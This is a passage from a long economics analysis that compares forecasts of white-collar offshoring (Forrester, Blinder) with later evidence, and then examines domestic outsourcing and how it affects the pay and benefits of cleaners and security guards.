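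Liu and Trefler (2008), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, cited Forrester's forecast as an example of consultants attracting business through "over-blown claims". A client who believes that competitors are about to move thousands of jobs abroad has a reason to buy advice.

A forecaster's commercial interest doesn't prove its numbers wrong. McKinsey also sold advice on offshoring, yet it forecast a modest change. Forrester publicized that most large companies were not offshoring at all, which suggests it was not only trying to frighten them. Levine notes that by 2005 Deloitte's consulting arm was predicting that outsourcing would lose its "holy grail" status and that many organizations would take work back.

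In an interview summarized in *More on latest Forrester report and misperceptions re offshoring* (Thryft, 2004), McCarthy said that the press had misunderstood his research and that Labor Department data did not contradict it. He argued that companies cut contractors first and don't have to report those cuts. He also rejected the idea that nobody could quantify the movement of jobs abroad, saying Forrester knew how foreign suppliers were building up their staff and how much pressure its clients were under to cut costs.

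Some of this is persuasive. Forrester's analysts told Miller about a company that banned its employees from using the word "offshore". But if companies hide the movement of jobs abroad from government surveys, the surveys can neither confirm nor refute Forrester's estimate.

### Why no official series exists

Nextgov's *Scant data on overseas outsourcing* (2005) reported GAO's finding that year that no federal data series "directly measures the extent of offshoring or its effects". When a bank sends its calls to Manila, for example, payroll and trade statistics each record one side of the move but not the link between the two. To count offshored jobs, an agency would have to trace work from an American job to a foreign one, and often only the company knows that the two are connected.

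The closest substitute for a count of jobs moved abroad was the government's survey of mass layoffs. In 2004 BLS began asking employers whether they had moved the work. In the first quarter, employers attributed 4,633 of 239,361 layoffs to moving work overseas and 9,985 to moving it within the United States. At that rate, they would attribute about 18,500 layoffs a year to overseas moves, compared with the 225,000 jobs that Forrester expected to leave in 2004. The survey covered less than 5 percent of workplaces, though these employed more than half of all workers, and some employers refused to answer. BLS ended the survey in 2013 after budget cuts, two years before Forrester's forecast period ended.

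Imports of business, professional and technical services rose from $21.2 billion in 1997 to $37.5 billion in 2002, but these dollar figures are hard to convert into jobs. A million dollars pays for 50 full-time programmers at the $10 an hour that the Associated Press gave for an Indian programmer, but only eight at the American rate of $60.

The dollar figures were in dispute. Official American data showed imports of computer services from India falling between 2001 and 2002, but the economist Josh Bivens told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he did not believe it. GAO later reported that the United States had recorded buying $420 million of such business services from India in 2003, while India had recorded selling about $8.7 billion to the United States.

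Much of this gap came from differences in definitions. The American figure left out purchases from a company's own subsidiaries, while India counted the earnings of Indian programmers working temporarily in the United States. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American trade data, says that adjusting for such differences removes or greatly reduces the gap. An analyst in 2004 could therefore have used official figures to argue either that offshoring to India was trivial or that it was already large.

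### Counting the people who do the work

Another way to check the forecast is to count workers in the countries that receive the jobs. In 2001 American multinationals employed 105,000 people in India and 82,000 in the Philippines, in factories as well as offices. These numbers exclude Indian-owned suppliers such as Infosys and Wipro, which did much of the work.

Industry associations in India and the Philippines have published broader counts. India's software and call-center companies employed about 1.1 million people in 2005, 2.3 million in 2010 and 3.5 million in 2015. The Philippine industry employed about 1.2 million in 2015. If four-fifths of the Indian staff worked on exports and about 60 percent of those exports went to American customers, about 1.7 million people in India were serving the United States in 2015. If about 70 percent of the Philippine staff also served American customers,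 they add 0.8 million, for a total of roughly 2.5 million.

The 2.5 million figure counts foreign workers, not American jobs that moved. Some of the work would not exist at American wages, such as a help line that a company keeps open all night only because staffing it in Manila is cheap. Each foreign worker may also replace more or less than one American. The figure omits Canada, Mexico, Ireland, Eastern Europe and every other supplier. If half of the 2.5 million replaced Americans, about 1.25 million jobs moved. If nearly all did, and other countries took several hundred thousand more jobs, close to 3 million moved.

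Forrester's forecast of 3.4 million jobs is just above that range. It was probably too high, perhaps by a factor of two or more, but not absurd. Its timing was less accurate than its total. Forrester expected as many jobs to leave in the five years after 2010 as in all the years before, but the Indian industry added about 1.2 million people in each half of the decade.

### What 3.3 million would mean for American employment

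The forecast of 3.3 million jobs moved abroad averages about 254,000 a year over the 13 years from the end of 2002 to the end of 2015, or 220,000 a year counting from 2000, as in the original model. American employers recorded about 59 million separations in 2015, including quits, layoffs and retirements. The average of 254,000 is about 0.4 percent of all those separations and 1.2 percent of the roughly 21 million that were layoffs and firings.

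Some occupations would have lost a larger share of their jobs than others. Forrester's figures imply that about 37,000 computer jobs would move abroad each year after 2003, or 1.3 percent of the 2002 total, compared with 0.2 percent for all payroll jobs.

Forrester estimated only how many jobs would move abroad, but many readers took its forecast to mean that the country would have 3.3 million fewer jobs. Time called the number "something of a mantra for the jobless recovery", and the Associated Press described it as a forecast of "long-term job loss". McCarthy expected growth in other kinds of work to make up for the jobs that left, and thought that many of them would disappear anyway.

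Payroll employment rose from 130 million at the end of 2002 to an average of about 142 million in 2015, despite the worst recession since the 1930s. Even computer occupations, which Forrester expected to lose the largest share of jobs to offshoring, employed more people than in 2002. These figures refute the prediction of a net loss, but they don't show whether employment would have grown faster without offshoring.

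The results of the studies that estimated a net effect depended largely on their assumptions. The model that Global Insight ran for ITAA projected that offshoring would add 589,000 American jobs by 2008 while halving the growth in technology jobs, from 490,000 to 244,000. Bivens, in *Truth and consequences of offshoring*, a paper for the Economic Policy Institute, objected that the model assumes the economy returns to full employment, so it could not have shown a lasting loss. The model's assumed 40 percent cost saving came largely from a McKinsey study of companies that had already chosen to send work to India, and these companies had the most to gain.

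### What happened to the workers

Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler, economists at the Universities of Alberta and Toronto, studied individual workers. The government's household survey interviews many of the same people in two consecutive Marches, so Liu and Trefler could see who had changed occupation, lost work or taken a pay cut in between. They linked each person's occupation to American trade with China and India in the matching service, such as computer services for programmers. This let them compare workers in occupations where such imports grew quickly with workers in occupations where they did not.

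In their 2008 paper, Liu and Trefler found that trade in services with China and India had almost no effect on American workers. The gains from selling services to the two countries slightly outweighed the losses from importing them. Liu and Trefler projected that if this trade kept growing at the rate of the previous nine years, exposed workers would earn about 1.5 percent more over the following nine and spend 0.1 percent less time unemployed.

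Liu and Trefler (2017) wrote in a draft study, *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, that it superseded their 2008 conclusions. The new study separated people who moved to better-paying occupations from those who moved to worse-paying ones, because an average over both groups can hide large changes in opposite directions.

In the published version of *A sorted tale of globalization*, Liu and Trefler (2019) used data for 1996 to 2007 to estimate the cumulative effect of ten years of rising service imports. The share of white-collar workers switching to a lower-paying occupation rose from 21 to 28 percent, and the share switching to a higher-paying one rose from 17 to 23 percent. Average earnings fell by only 1 percent, but they fell by 15 percent among people who moved to lower-paying occupations and by 47 percent among people who became unemployed.

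Their estimate for unemployment was imprecise, but it suggests a rise in the white-collar rate from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent in the 2017 draft. If that half-point rise applied to all 57 million jobs in the occupations Forrester considered, about 280,000 more people would have been out of work. Forrester expected about a million jobs to have moved abroad by 2006. Both numbers could be right, because most people who lose a job to offshoring find another one, often at lower pay.

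Liu and Trefler's data cover only services that American companies bought from unrelated suppliers. If a bank opened its own call center in Manila, the data would exclude its imports from that center. In *Offshore Outsourcers Said To Seek Risk Balance*, McCarthy told InformationWeek that multinationals accounted for 76 percent of the service jobs that had moved. Some of them bought from outside suppliers, but many ran their own centers abroad, so Liu and Trefler's estimates may miss a large part of the effect.

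## Scores of which jobs could be done abroad

Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, scored 817 occupations by how easily their work could be done abroad. He estimated that employers could move 22 to 29 percent of American jobs, about ten times as many as Forrester had predicted would leave. Over the next decade, employment in the high-scoring occupations grew about as fast as in the others. The scores were better at predicting which Americans would start working from home.

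### Blinder's procedure

Blinder divided services into personal ones, such as child care and surgery, which must be delivered in person, and impersonal ones, such as typing and securities analysis, which can be delivered electronically with little loss of quality. Both groups include well-paid and badly paid work, so the division does not follow skill.

In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he guessed from industry totals that 42 to 56 million jobs were exposed, or 30 to 40 percent of the total. Industries are a crude unit for this purpose, because a hospital employs nurses and also people who type up doctors' dictation. Blinder (2009), in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, a paper he had first circulated in 2007, therefore rated occupations. He and a research assistant worked from O*NET, a database developed for the Labor Department that describes each occupation's tasks and rates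 the importance of 41 standard activities, such as "assisting and caring for others", from 0 to 100. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Ask whether the worker has to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, as with taxi drivers and nurses, the score is 25 or less and the job counts as impossible to offshore.
2. If not, ask whether the worker has to be near the rest of the work unit. If not, as with editors and programmers, the score is between 76 and 100.
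3. If the worker does have to be with the unit, ask whether the whole unit could move abroad. A factory could, so its workers score between 51 and 75. If the unit has to stay in the country, the score is between 26 and 50.
4. Choose a number within that range by judging how much the job depends on face-to-face contact, and so how much the quality would suffer at a distance.
5. Pick the lowest score that counts as offshorable, and add up the jobs in every occupation at or above it.

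Blinder's scores only rank occupations by how easily the work could move abroad. He gave data-entry keyers 100 and medical transcriptionists 95, which means that data entry is easier to move. The gap doesn't mean that it is 5 percent easier, and a score of 95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance that the job will leave. He used the mix of jobs in 2004, looked ahead "a decade or two" and assumed that communications would improve steadily without a breakthrough. He therefore scored college teaching as impossible to offshore, although he could imagine a hologram of a professor in Bangalore lecturing at Princeton.

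### Three occupations by hand

A data-entry keyer can work anywhere and does not need colleagues nearby, so the answers to the first two questions put the job's score between 76 and 100. O*NET rates the importance of caring for others at 4 out of 100 for this job, compared with 84 for a child care worker, and the importance of personal relationships at 25. Nothing in the job lowers the score, and Blinder set it at 100.

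Financial analysts also pass the first two questions. Their most important activities are analyzing data (96), getting information (94) and working with computers (92), all of which they can do from a distance. But relationships rate 84 and influencing others rates 62. Blinder gave financial analysts a score of 76, the lowest in the top range.

Sales managers resemble financial analysts in some ratings. Relationships also rate 84 for them, and computers 85. But selling rates 78 and dealing directly with the public 74, against 28 for the analysts. Blinder decided that sales managers have to be with their teams, which have to be in the United States, and chose 26, the lowest score in that range. That is 50 points below the analysts' score, mostly because sales managers deal with customers much more.

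The bank call handler in the earlier example would be a customer service representative. Blinder had no data on how many representatives work by phone and how many travel to see clients, so he split the occupation into four equal parts. He scored three of them 94, 70 and 38 and classed the fourth as not offshorable. He did the same with general office clerks. About 4 million of the 37.8 million jobs in his highest total come from splits of this kind, so they depend on his assumption that the four parts are equal.

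### Moving the line

Blinder offered three cutoffs for which jobs could be done abroad. The first row of the table adds a stricter one, which counts only jobs that a person could do alone from anywhere.

| Lowest score counted | Jobs (millions) | Share of 2004 jobs (percent) | Just inside the line | Just outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 8.2 | 6.3 | Financial analysts | Database administrators |
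| 51 | 28.9 | 22.2 | Paralegals | Travel agents, file clerks |
| 37 | 33.4 | 25.6 | Aerospace engineers | Broadcast technicians |
| 26 | 37.8 | 29.0 | Sales managers | Architects, photographers |

He called a cutoff score of 51 too restrictive and a cutoff of 26 possibly too aggressive, and thought the share was most likely 26 to 29 percent. More than a third of the increase from 25.6 to 29.0 percent comes from one occupation, the 1.6 million stock clerks and order fillers, whom he scored 34.

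The totals also include factory jobs. By the occupation codes in Blinder's appendix, about 8.9 million of the 28.9 million jobs scored 51 or above were production jobs such as welding and assembly. Without them, the conservative estimate is about 20 million, or 15 percent of all jobs. That is the figure to compare with Forrester's 3.4 million service jobs.

Because the scores were judgments, Blinder checked whether other people would make the same ones. He asked a human resources professional to rate the occupations independently, and they agreed on whether a job was offshorable at all for 587 of 799 occupations, or 73 percent. He reported a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the formula he printed, applied to the counts in his table, gives about 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. A larger check, in which 901 Harvard MBA students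 rated the occupations in teams, went better. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with his, and they put the offshorable share at 21 to 42 percent.

### "Could" and "will"

In the 2009 paper, Blinder described his figures as outer limits. He wrote that employers would move only a fraction of the offshorable jobs, just as some steel jobs had stayed in the country.

In *Offshoring*, a paper for a Harvard symposium, Blinder (2007) went further and predicted that Americans would lose "tens of millions" of jobs to offshoring during a painful transition of several decades. In the same paper he denied claiming that 30 to 40 million Americans would lose their jobs. He expected a net loss of about zero because displaced workers would find other work. Still, "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, which is at least half the jobs he thought exposed. Spread over 30 years, 20 million is about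 670,000 jobs a year, roughly three times Forrester's rate. The prediction is a forecast because it gives a quantity and a horizon of two to three decades.

Many readers ignored the distinction. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, summarized the *Foreign Affairs* article as predicting that one in three American jobs was likely to go overseas. In March 2007 the Wall Street Journal wrote of up to 40 million jobs at risk "in the next decade or two", in a story Mankiw reprinted on his blog (*My Father is Darth Vader*, 2007). The Economic Policy Institute used prominent forecasts of service offshoring to estimate how globalization could affect wages, and warned that it could erase all the gains workers without a four-year degree had made since 1979.

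Other economists objected that jobs could potentially move into the United States as well as out of it. In another post that spring, *Blinder on Offshoring*, Mankiw (2007) pointed out that the same jobs were "equally onshorable", since services that can be supplied from abroad can also be supplied to customers abroad. On the policy site VoxEU, the trade economist Richard Baldwin cited data up to 2003 showing that the United States sold more computing and other business services to the world than it bought. Blinder accepted that there would be some onshoring, but he was worried about the transition, during which he expected offshoring to destroy far more American jobs than it created.

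### Rival measures

J. Bradford Jensen and Lori Kletzer relied on geographic data instead of personal judgment, inferring that an occupation's output is tradable if the occupation is geographically concentrated. Barbers are spread roughly in proportion to population because people get their hair cut locally, while software companies can cluster in a few places and sell everywhere. By this measure, 38 percent of workers were in tradable occupations in 2000.

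That total is close to Blinder's first guess, and a review of a book on the debate, Issues in Science and Technology's *Job prospects*, described this as reassuring after calling Blinder's method primitive. But the similar totals are weak support for either method, because the two selected very different jobs. Kletzer's measure rates lawyers and judges 96 percent tradable and data-entry keyers 7 percent, while Blinder scored data-entry keyers high and lawyers and judges low. Lawyers cluster in big cities and serve clients from elsewhere, but a New York firm's ability to serve Ohio does not mean that a firm in Mumbai could do the same. Data-entry clerks work in offices everywhere, although most of those offices could send the work away.

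Blinder also tried a mechanical ranking based on five O*NET activities that suggest personal contact. Its rank correlation with his own ranking was only 0.16. It placed telemarketers among the jobs that were harder to move abroad, because selling and influencing people matter so much in their work and the formula didn't include whether they do it by phone.

Blinder and Alan Krueger then surveyed workers in a 2008 household survey. They measured offshorability using workers' direct answers, their answers to questions about their tasks, and the ratings of professional coders who read the job descriptions. Each measure classed about a quarter of jobs as offshorable. They found that routine work was no more offshorable than other work, and that offshorability had no systematic effect on pay or the chance of a layoff. Blinder's earlier paper had found a pay gap of about 13 percent between people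 in the most offshorable occupations and others with similar education.

### Ozimek's test

In an early check, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that 18 of the 22 largest occupations in Blinder's ranking had grown between 2002 and 2005. Total employment in the 22 rose 7.7 percent, although the number of programmers fell by nearly 15 percent. Cato chose the occupations that were largest at the end of the period, which favors ones that grew. It also included a group of 916,000 business specialists whom Blinder had placed just outside his cutoff for jobs that could be done abroad.

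Adam Ozimek, then chief economist at the freelance marketplace Upwork, ran a broader test in *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2019). He matched Blinder's scores to 414 occupations in the American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey by the Census Bureau, and found no relation between an occupation's score and its job growth over roughly the following decade. The result held when he weighted occupations by size, when he left out those Blinder had not ranked, and when he dropped those he could match only by averaging several scores.

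The New York Times reported the counts behind the chart. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable and that Ozimek could match, 15 gained jobs and 11 lost them. All 26 together lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. The next tier, which Blinder had called offshorable, gained more than 1.5 million.

Blinder had noticed that his scores were also unrelated to the growth the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for 2004 to 2014, and he took this as a reason to doubt the projections. Ozimek's evidence suggests that the bureau was right to ignore the scores.

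Ozimek then compared the scores with the share of people in each occupation who worked at home. In 2017 that share was higher in the occupations Blinder had rated easy to offshore, and had also risen most in them. The relationship was highly significant in every version of the analysis. He concluded that companies had used better communications to employ Americans remotely rather than to replace them.

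Blinder largely conceded the point. He told The New York Times that he had wrongly assumed the huge wage gap would push the work to India rather than South Dakota, and that people worried about offshoring at the time had given little thought to the other costs of moving work. The economist Jayakumar (2019), in *The White-Collar Job Apocalypse That Didn’t Happen*, complained that the article ignored the critics of the 2000s, some of whom had already made the same point.

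### How much the test can show

Upwork earns money when companies hire remote workers, so Ozimek's employer had an interest in his conclusion that remote work is good for Americans. His central test doesn't depend on Upwork's data, though, and anyone can repeat it with Blinder's published scores and the census survey. The company's interest matters more where the report uses Upwork's own records. There, Ozimek notes that American clients hire more freelancers from the United States than from any other country, which could be true even if most of the freelancers they hire live abroad.

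The period includes the recession of 2007–09. Construction jobs, which cannot move abroad, were still fewer in 2017 than in 2007, which makes the low-scoring occupations look worse and could hide losses among the high-scoring ones. Health care, which also scores low, grew through the recession, while factory jobs, which score in the 60s and 70s, declined. Those two changes would have made offshoring look more harmful than it was. Because these large changes push in opposite directions, the absence of a relation between scores and job growth is not a clean measure of offshoring's effect.

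Offshoring could have slowed job growth in some occupations even if they grew as fast as others. Suppose demand for software would have raised the number of programming jobs by 30 percent, but companies sent a third of the new jobs to India. Programming jobs would then grow by 20 percent. If nursing jobs also grew by 20 percent, the test would show no effect from offshoring. Ozimek did not estimate how much each occupation would have grown without offshoring.

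Staff counts in India and the Philippines suggest that between 1.25 and 3 million jobs had moved by 2015, or 4 to 10 percent of the 28.9 million jobs that Blinder scored 51 or higher. Occupations often grow or shrink by 20 or 30 percent in a decade for other reasons, so a 4 percent loss would be hard to detect among 414 occupations, but a 10 percent loss would probably have been detectable. The test is therefore strong evidence against the loss of tens of millions of jobs at a roughly even pace, but weak evidence against Forrester's forecast.

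Blinder's forecast covers two to three decades, ending between 2027 and 2037, so Ozimek tested only the first part of it. But for the forecast to come true, nearly all of the job losses would have to happen in the remaining years.

### Five occupations twenty years later

The table compares the employment figures Blinder used with BLS figures for 2024, or 2023 for data-entry keyers. The later figures include some self-employed people and the earlier ones don't, so small differences mean little.

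| Occupation | Blinder's score | Jobs, 2004 | Jobs, 2023–24 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | 389,000 | 121,000 | Down by two-thirds |
| Data-entry keyers | 100 | 297,000 | About 150,000 | Down by half |
| Actuaries | 96 | 16,000 | 34,000 | Doubled |
| Customer service representatives | 94, 70, 38 or not offshorable | 2.1 million | 2.8 million | Up by a third |
| Software developers | 74 | 777,000 | 1.7 million | More than doubled |

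Programmers seem to be the strongest example in support of Blinder's forecast, and offshoring surely took some of their jobs. But BLS counts people who mainly write code to someone else's design as programmers, and people who also design the software as developers. As the work changed, many employers stopped hiring for the narrower job. The combined number of programmers and developers rose from about 1.2 million to 1.8 million.

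The number of actuaries doubled, even though their work, calculating risks for insurers, is as easy to send abroad electronically as a programmer's. An American actuary usually needs years of professional exams and a knowledge of state insurance rules. O*NET's activities do not capture these requirements, which a lower-paid graduate abroad would have to meet. Law can be an even greater barrier. In his 2007 paper, Blinder wondered whether radiologists should worry, but noted that regulation severely restricted sending scans abroad.

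Data entry declined for at least two reasons. Some of the work moved to cheaper countries, but document-reading software and websites where customers type in their own details eliminated much of it. Blinder argued in 2009 that whether a job could be done at a distance mattered more for offshoring than whether it followed rules that a computer could learn. He was right about offshoring, but when a job has both features, a fall in employment is poor evidence for his scores because automation may have caused it.

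Customer service is the clearest example of what a count of American jobs misses. The United States had 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024, about as many as in the mid-2010s. Call-center employment in the Philippines nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025, according to industry data reported in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). Not all of those workers serve Americans, but the pattern is what one would expect if the bank in the earlier example kept its staff in Ohio and put its next hundred jobs in Manila.

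### Remote work, and hiring abroad since the pandemic

Remote work was growing before the pandemic, as Ozimek said, but it was too rare to explain why the jobs stayed. The share of Americans who worked at home rose from 3.3 percent in 2000 to 5.2 percent in 2017. Most people whose jobs could have gone to India still worked in an office. In 2019, 12.4 percent of programmers and 6.3 percent of phone workers worked at home, according to a footnote in *Working Remotely*, a study of call-center workers.

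The pandemic changed that within weeks. In the census survey, the share working at home reached 17.9 percent in 2021 and was still about 14 percent in 2023. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyze nearly 600 million job advertisements in five English-speaking countries, and found that the share offering at least one remote day a week in the United States more than tripled between 2019 and 2026. Blinder's first two questions, whether a worker has to be at a given place and whether she has to be near her colleagues, turned out to be useful for judging which jobs could be done from home.

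Much of the newly movable work stayed in the country. *Who "Controls" Where Work Shall be Done?* (2025), a study of company rules after the pandemic, found that most of the remote-oriented firms in its sample recruited within their own country, although hiring across borders was not unusual. ADP Research's *Long-distance work and compensation*, which uses payroll records of 1.3 million workers at large American employers, describes "domestic offshoring", in which companies increasingly concentrate their most valuable jobs in expensive cities and put rank-and-file jobs in cheaper parts of the country, much as Blinder's remark about South Dakota would suggest.

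Some economists thought that experience with remote work would finally start moving jobs abroad in large numbers. A manager who has run a team by video for a year has less reason to care whether its members live in Denver or Bangalore. Nick Bloom, a Stanford economist who studies remote work, told Business Insider that by 2025 people would be astonished to find that 3 million jobs had left the country. He later gave a longer horizon, estimating that about 15 percent of service support jobs, such as software development and customer service, could move overseas within the decade (Fortune, 2023).

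No official count exists to check the 3 million or Forrester's nearly identical number. The best evidence is *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), a study by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs with two academic economists. It used online professional profiles to follow staff at American companies that employ people both at home and abroad. Between 2019 and 2024, jobs well suited to remote work grew 48.7 percent abroad and 34.2 percent in the United States. Jobs poorly suited to it grew about 29 percent in both places.

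Suitability for remote work, which is close to what Blinder scored, is now associated with faster job growth abroad. But remote-friendly jobs also grew faster than other jobs in the United States. A company can hire more developers in both Austin and Hyderabad, so a test that uses only US data would miss the growth abroad.

The total shift was modest. The share of these companies' staff who worked abroad rose from 27.3 percent in 2017 to just over 30 percent in 2024, and the rise slowed after the middle of 2022. American multinationals employ more than 40 million people worldwide, so three percentage points would be about 1.3 million jobs over seven years, well short of 3 million. Some of those people serve foreign customers and replaced nobody at home, and part of the rise may reflect profile data that covers workers in India and the Philippines better each year. A survey by the Federal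 Reserve Bank of Atlanta also suggests a modest shift, with about 7 percent of senior managers saying that they were moving more jobs abroad because of remote work, Texas Standard reported.

Employment in the American industries with many high-scoring jobs has weakened since then. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that a group of white-collar sectors including banking, software, consulting and accounting added 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 and lost 191,000 a year in the three years before February 2026. Repeating Ozimek's test with these years included might show worse results for workers in high-scoring jobs, but offshoring would not necessarily be the cause. Axios points to excess hiring during the pandemic and to new technology, and the losses came after the move abroad had slowed.

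Companies might also combine the two, using AI coding tools to make cheaper programmers abroad more productive. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) studied 4,509 firms that already had staff in India and found no evidence that they shifted technical hiring there after adopting GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. It estimated that hiring in India had fallen about 6 percent a year later, but the margin of error ranged from a third fewer hires to a third more.

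## Outsourcing inside the country

A janitor has to be in the building she cleans, so by Blinder's first question her employer can't send her job abroad. But it can still move the job out of the company. The Upjohn Institute, a labor research organization in Michigan, reports in its review *Lower wage service jobs* that 2 to 3 percent of American cleaners and security guards worked for business service contractors in 1950, and 25 to 30 percent in 2015. Most of the contractors' cleaners and guards hold ordinary jobs, but on average they earn less than those a company employs directly and are less likely to have health insurance through work.

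### From the payroll to a contract

In 2005 the carmaker Daimler, as part of a cost-cutting program, moved several of its staff cafeterias into a separate subsidiary and later sold parts of it to service companies. Goldschmidt and Schmieder report in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing* (2016) that most of the cafeteria workers kept working in the same places for a different employer.

Companies also outsource by laying off employees. *The Displacement Effects of Domestic Outsourcing* (Felix and Wong, 2026) reports that when Brazil loosened its outsourcing rules in 1993 and 1994, companies laid off their security guards and kept their other staff. They rarely transferred the guards to contractors. A company can also outsource without anyone changing employer, for example by hiring a logistics contractor when it opens a new warehouse.

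Payroll and call handling can also be done off-site, because one provider can serve hundreds of clients from its own offices. Some contractors hire subcontractors. The Upjohn Institute gives the example of a hospital that hires a large cleaning company, which hires a smaller one to do the work.

Most contractors' workers are ordinary employees, not contingent workers, like the bank's call handler after the company across town hired her. Few of them meet the household supplement's narrow definition of a contract-firm worker, which covered only 862,000 people in 2023. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that about 28,000 of those people cleaned buildings or tended grounds, or 0.5 percent of the 5.8 million people in those occupations.

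### Four counts of the same trade

To count outsourced workers, researchers usually compare each worker's occupation with the employer's industry. In *Does Outsourcing Reduce Wages in the Low-Wage Service Occupations?*, Dube and Kaplan (2010) counted janitors as outsourced if they worked for building services companies, and guards if they worked for security companies. This works because those industries sell almost entirely to other businesses.

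These industry codes do not identify outsourcing in many other jobs. They group Sodexho, which runs university dining halls, with restaurants, so a cook's code does not show whether a university has outsourced its kitchen. The same problem arises for laundry workers and gardeners. In Germany, Goldschmidt and Schmieder found that growing shares of accountants, phone operators and computer staff worked for business service firms. They left these occupations out of their wage estimates because technology was also changing the jobs themselves.

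Estimates of contracting out depend on who supplies the data, even for janitors and guards. In *What Do We Know about Contracting Out in the United States?*, Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2009) warned of inconsistencies between data sets. Their own estimates, which the Upjohn Institute quotes, are far higher than those from household surveys.

| Source | Who answers | Period | Cleaners working for contractors (percent) | Guards working for contractors (percent) |
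|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dube and Kaplan | Households | 1983–85 | 16 | 40 |
| Dube and Kaplan | Households | 1998–2000 | 22 | 50 |
| Dey and colleagues | Employers | 2000 | Almost half | Over 70 |
| Household supplement | Households | 2023 | 0.5 (with groundskeepers) | 2.4 (with police and firefighters) |

A guard who has been at the same bank for years may tell an interviewer that he works for the bank, just as some freelancers say they work for their clients. Dube and Kaplan acknowledge that such mistakes are likely. The employer data may also include agency temps, whom Dube and Kaplan left out. The sources show that contractors' share was large and had grown, but their estimates of its size differ by a factor of two.

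### RAND's forecast

RAND expected companies to concentrate on their core products over the following 10 to 15 years and buy in the rest, from industrial design and parts to computing and human resources. It was right about the direction. *Domestic Outsourcing in the United States* (Dorn, Schmieder and Spletzer, 2018) used census data to follow food, cleaning, security and logistics jobs, and found that they had been moving to business service firms faster since the 2007–09 recession, within RAND's forecast period.

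RAND's forecast that firms would outsource more noncore work was a safe one, because it gave no number and the trend was decades old. According to the Upjohn Institute, most of the growth in outsourced cleaning and security came in the 1970s and 1980s, and growth slowed in the 1990s before picking up again in the 2000s. RAND did not say whether it expected the fast pace or the slow one. The evidence is also best for cleaners and guards, while the support functions RAND named, computing and human resources, are much harder to track. The forecast may have been too narrow in covering only noncore work. The Minneapolis Fed's *Domestic outsourcing is on the rise* cites a 2023 strike at the health care company Kaiser Permanente that was partly over the outsourcing of critical health care duties.

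Some evidence supports RAND's explanation that information technology makes it easier to coordinate work across companies. *Cutting hours through outsourcing* (Godechot and Lojkine, 2026) describes a study in which Bergeaud and colleagues found that domestic outsourcing increased in French cities after broadband arrived between 1999 and 2007. Malone had started from the same premise, but cheaper communication moved work out of companies mostly to other companies with their own employees, rather than to freelancers.

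### What the workers lost

Dube and Kaplan used the monthly household survey from 1983 to 2000 to compare the pay of in-house and contracted janitors and guards. In-house janitors earned $9.22 an hour on average, and contractors' janitors earned $7.89. In-house guards earned $10.84, and contractors' guards earned $8.50. Some of the gap reflects differences between the workers, since contractors' guards had less schooling on average. Depending on the method, Dube and Kaplan estimated the pay penalty of working for a contractor at 4 to 7 percent for janitors and 8 to 24 percent for guards.

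Dube and Kaplan's most persuasive estimates come from people who moved between a contractor and a direct employer in the year between the survey's two questions about pay. The same person earned about 7 percent less as a contractor's janitor than as an in-house one, and 8 to 11 percent less as a contractor's guard. They also checked whether contractors paid all their workers less, and found that office clerks at the same contractors earned about as much as similar clerks elsewhere.

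The gap in health insurance was larger than the gap in pay. About 49 percent of in-house janitors had coverage through their employer, compared with 24 percent of janitors working for contractors. Among guards, the shares were 60 percent in-house and 38 percent at contractors. Among workers who moved between in-house and contract jobs, the difference in coverage was smaller, at about 5 percentage points for janitors and 15 for guards, so part of the raw gap probably reflects differences in the workers contractors hire.

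Goldschmidt and Schmieder could track groups of workers because Germany's social security records link every covered employee to an employer. They found about 1,000 cases between 1975 and 2009 in which at least ten people left a workplace of 50 or more and were all working the next year at the same cleaning, catering, security or logistics firm, while the old employer stayed in business. Within three years, the workers who moved earned about 10 percent less than people in the same industry and occupation with similar wage histories, and the gap lasted at least ten years. The workers who moved still worked as many days a year as before.

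Many large companies pay more than other employers would for the same person, because of union agreements or because wide pay gaps within a company cause resentment. Goldschmidt and Schmieder measured this premium by tracking how people's pay changed when they switched employers. A workplace that paid its other staff 10 percent above the norm paid its cleaners, cooks, guards and drivers about 8 percent above it. When these workers moved to a contractor, they lost a premium of about 10 percent, which accounts for the entire fall in their wages.

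Suppose a bank pays a janitor $20 an hour plus $6 in benefits. A contractor pays her $18 plus $2 in benefits, adds $3 for supervision and profit, and charges the bank $23. The bank saves $3 an hour and the janitor loses $6 for the same work. The bank could have cut her pay directly, but that might have meant a fight with the union or with colleagues who thought it unfair.

The loss may be smaller in the United States. Dorn and colleagues applied the German approach to American payroll records and found a preliminary long-run loss of about 5 percent. The Upjohn Institute gives their range as 2 to 5 percent. American employers may have been paying a smaller wage premium to begin with. The estimate could also be too low because, as Equitable Growth's *Domestic outsourcing in the United States* explains, the American records don't include occupations. A researcher who sees 30 people leave a hospital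 for a service company can't be sure they were its cleaners.

All these comparisons leave out any pay lost by workers who stayed in-house. Goldschmidt and Schmieder cite a 2001 Harvard University committee, which found that competition from contractors had pushed the university's unions to bring wages down to contractors' rates. If that happened widely, the gap between in-house and contract pay understates how much pay both groups lost to outsourcing.

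### Jobs and hours

The finding that outsourced German workers kept working as many days as before is partly a result of the method. It counted people as outsourced only if they were at the old employer one year and at the contractor the next, so it excluded anyone who lost the job in between.

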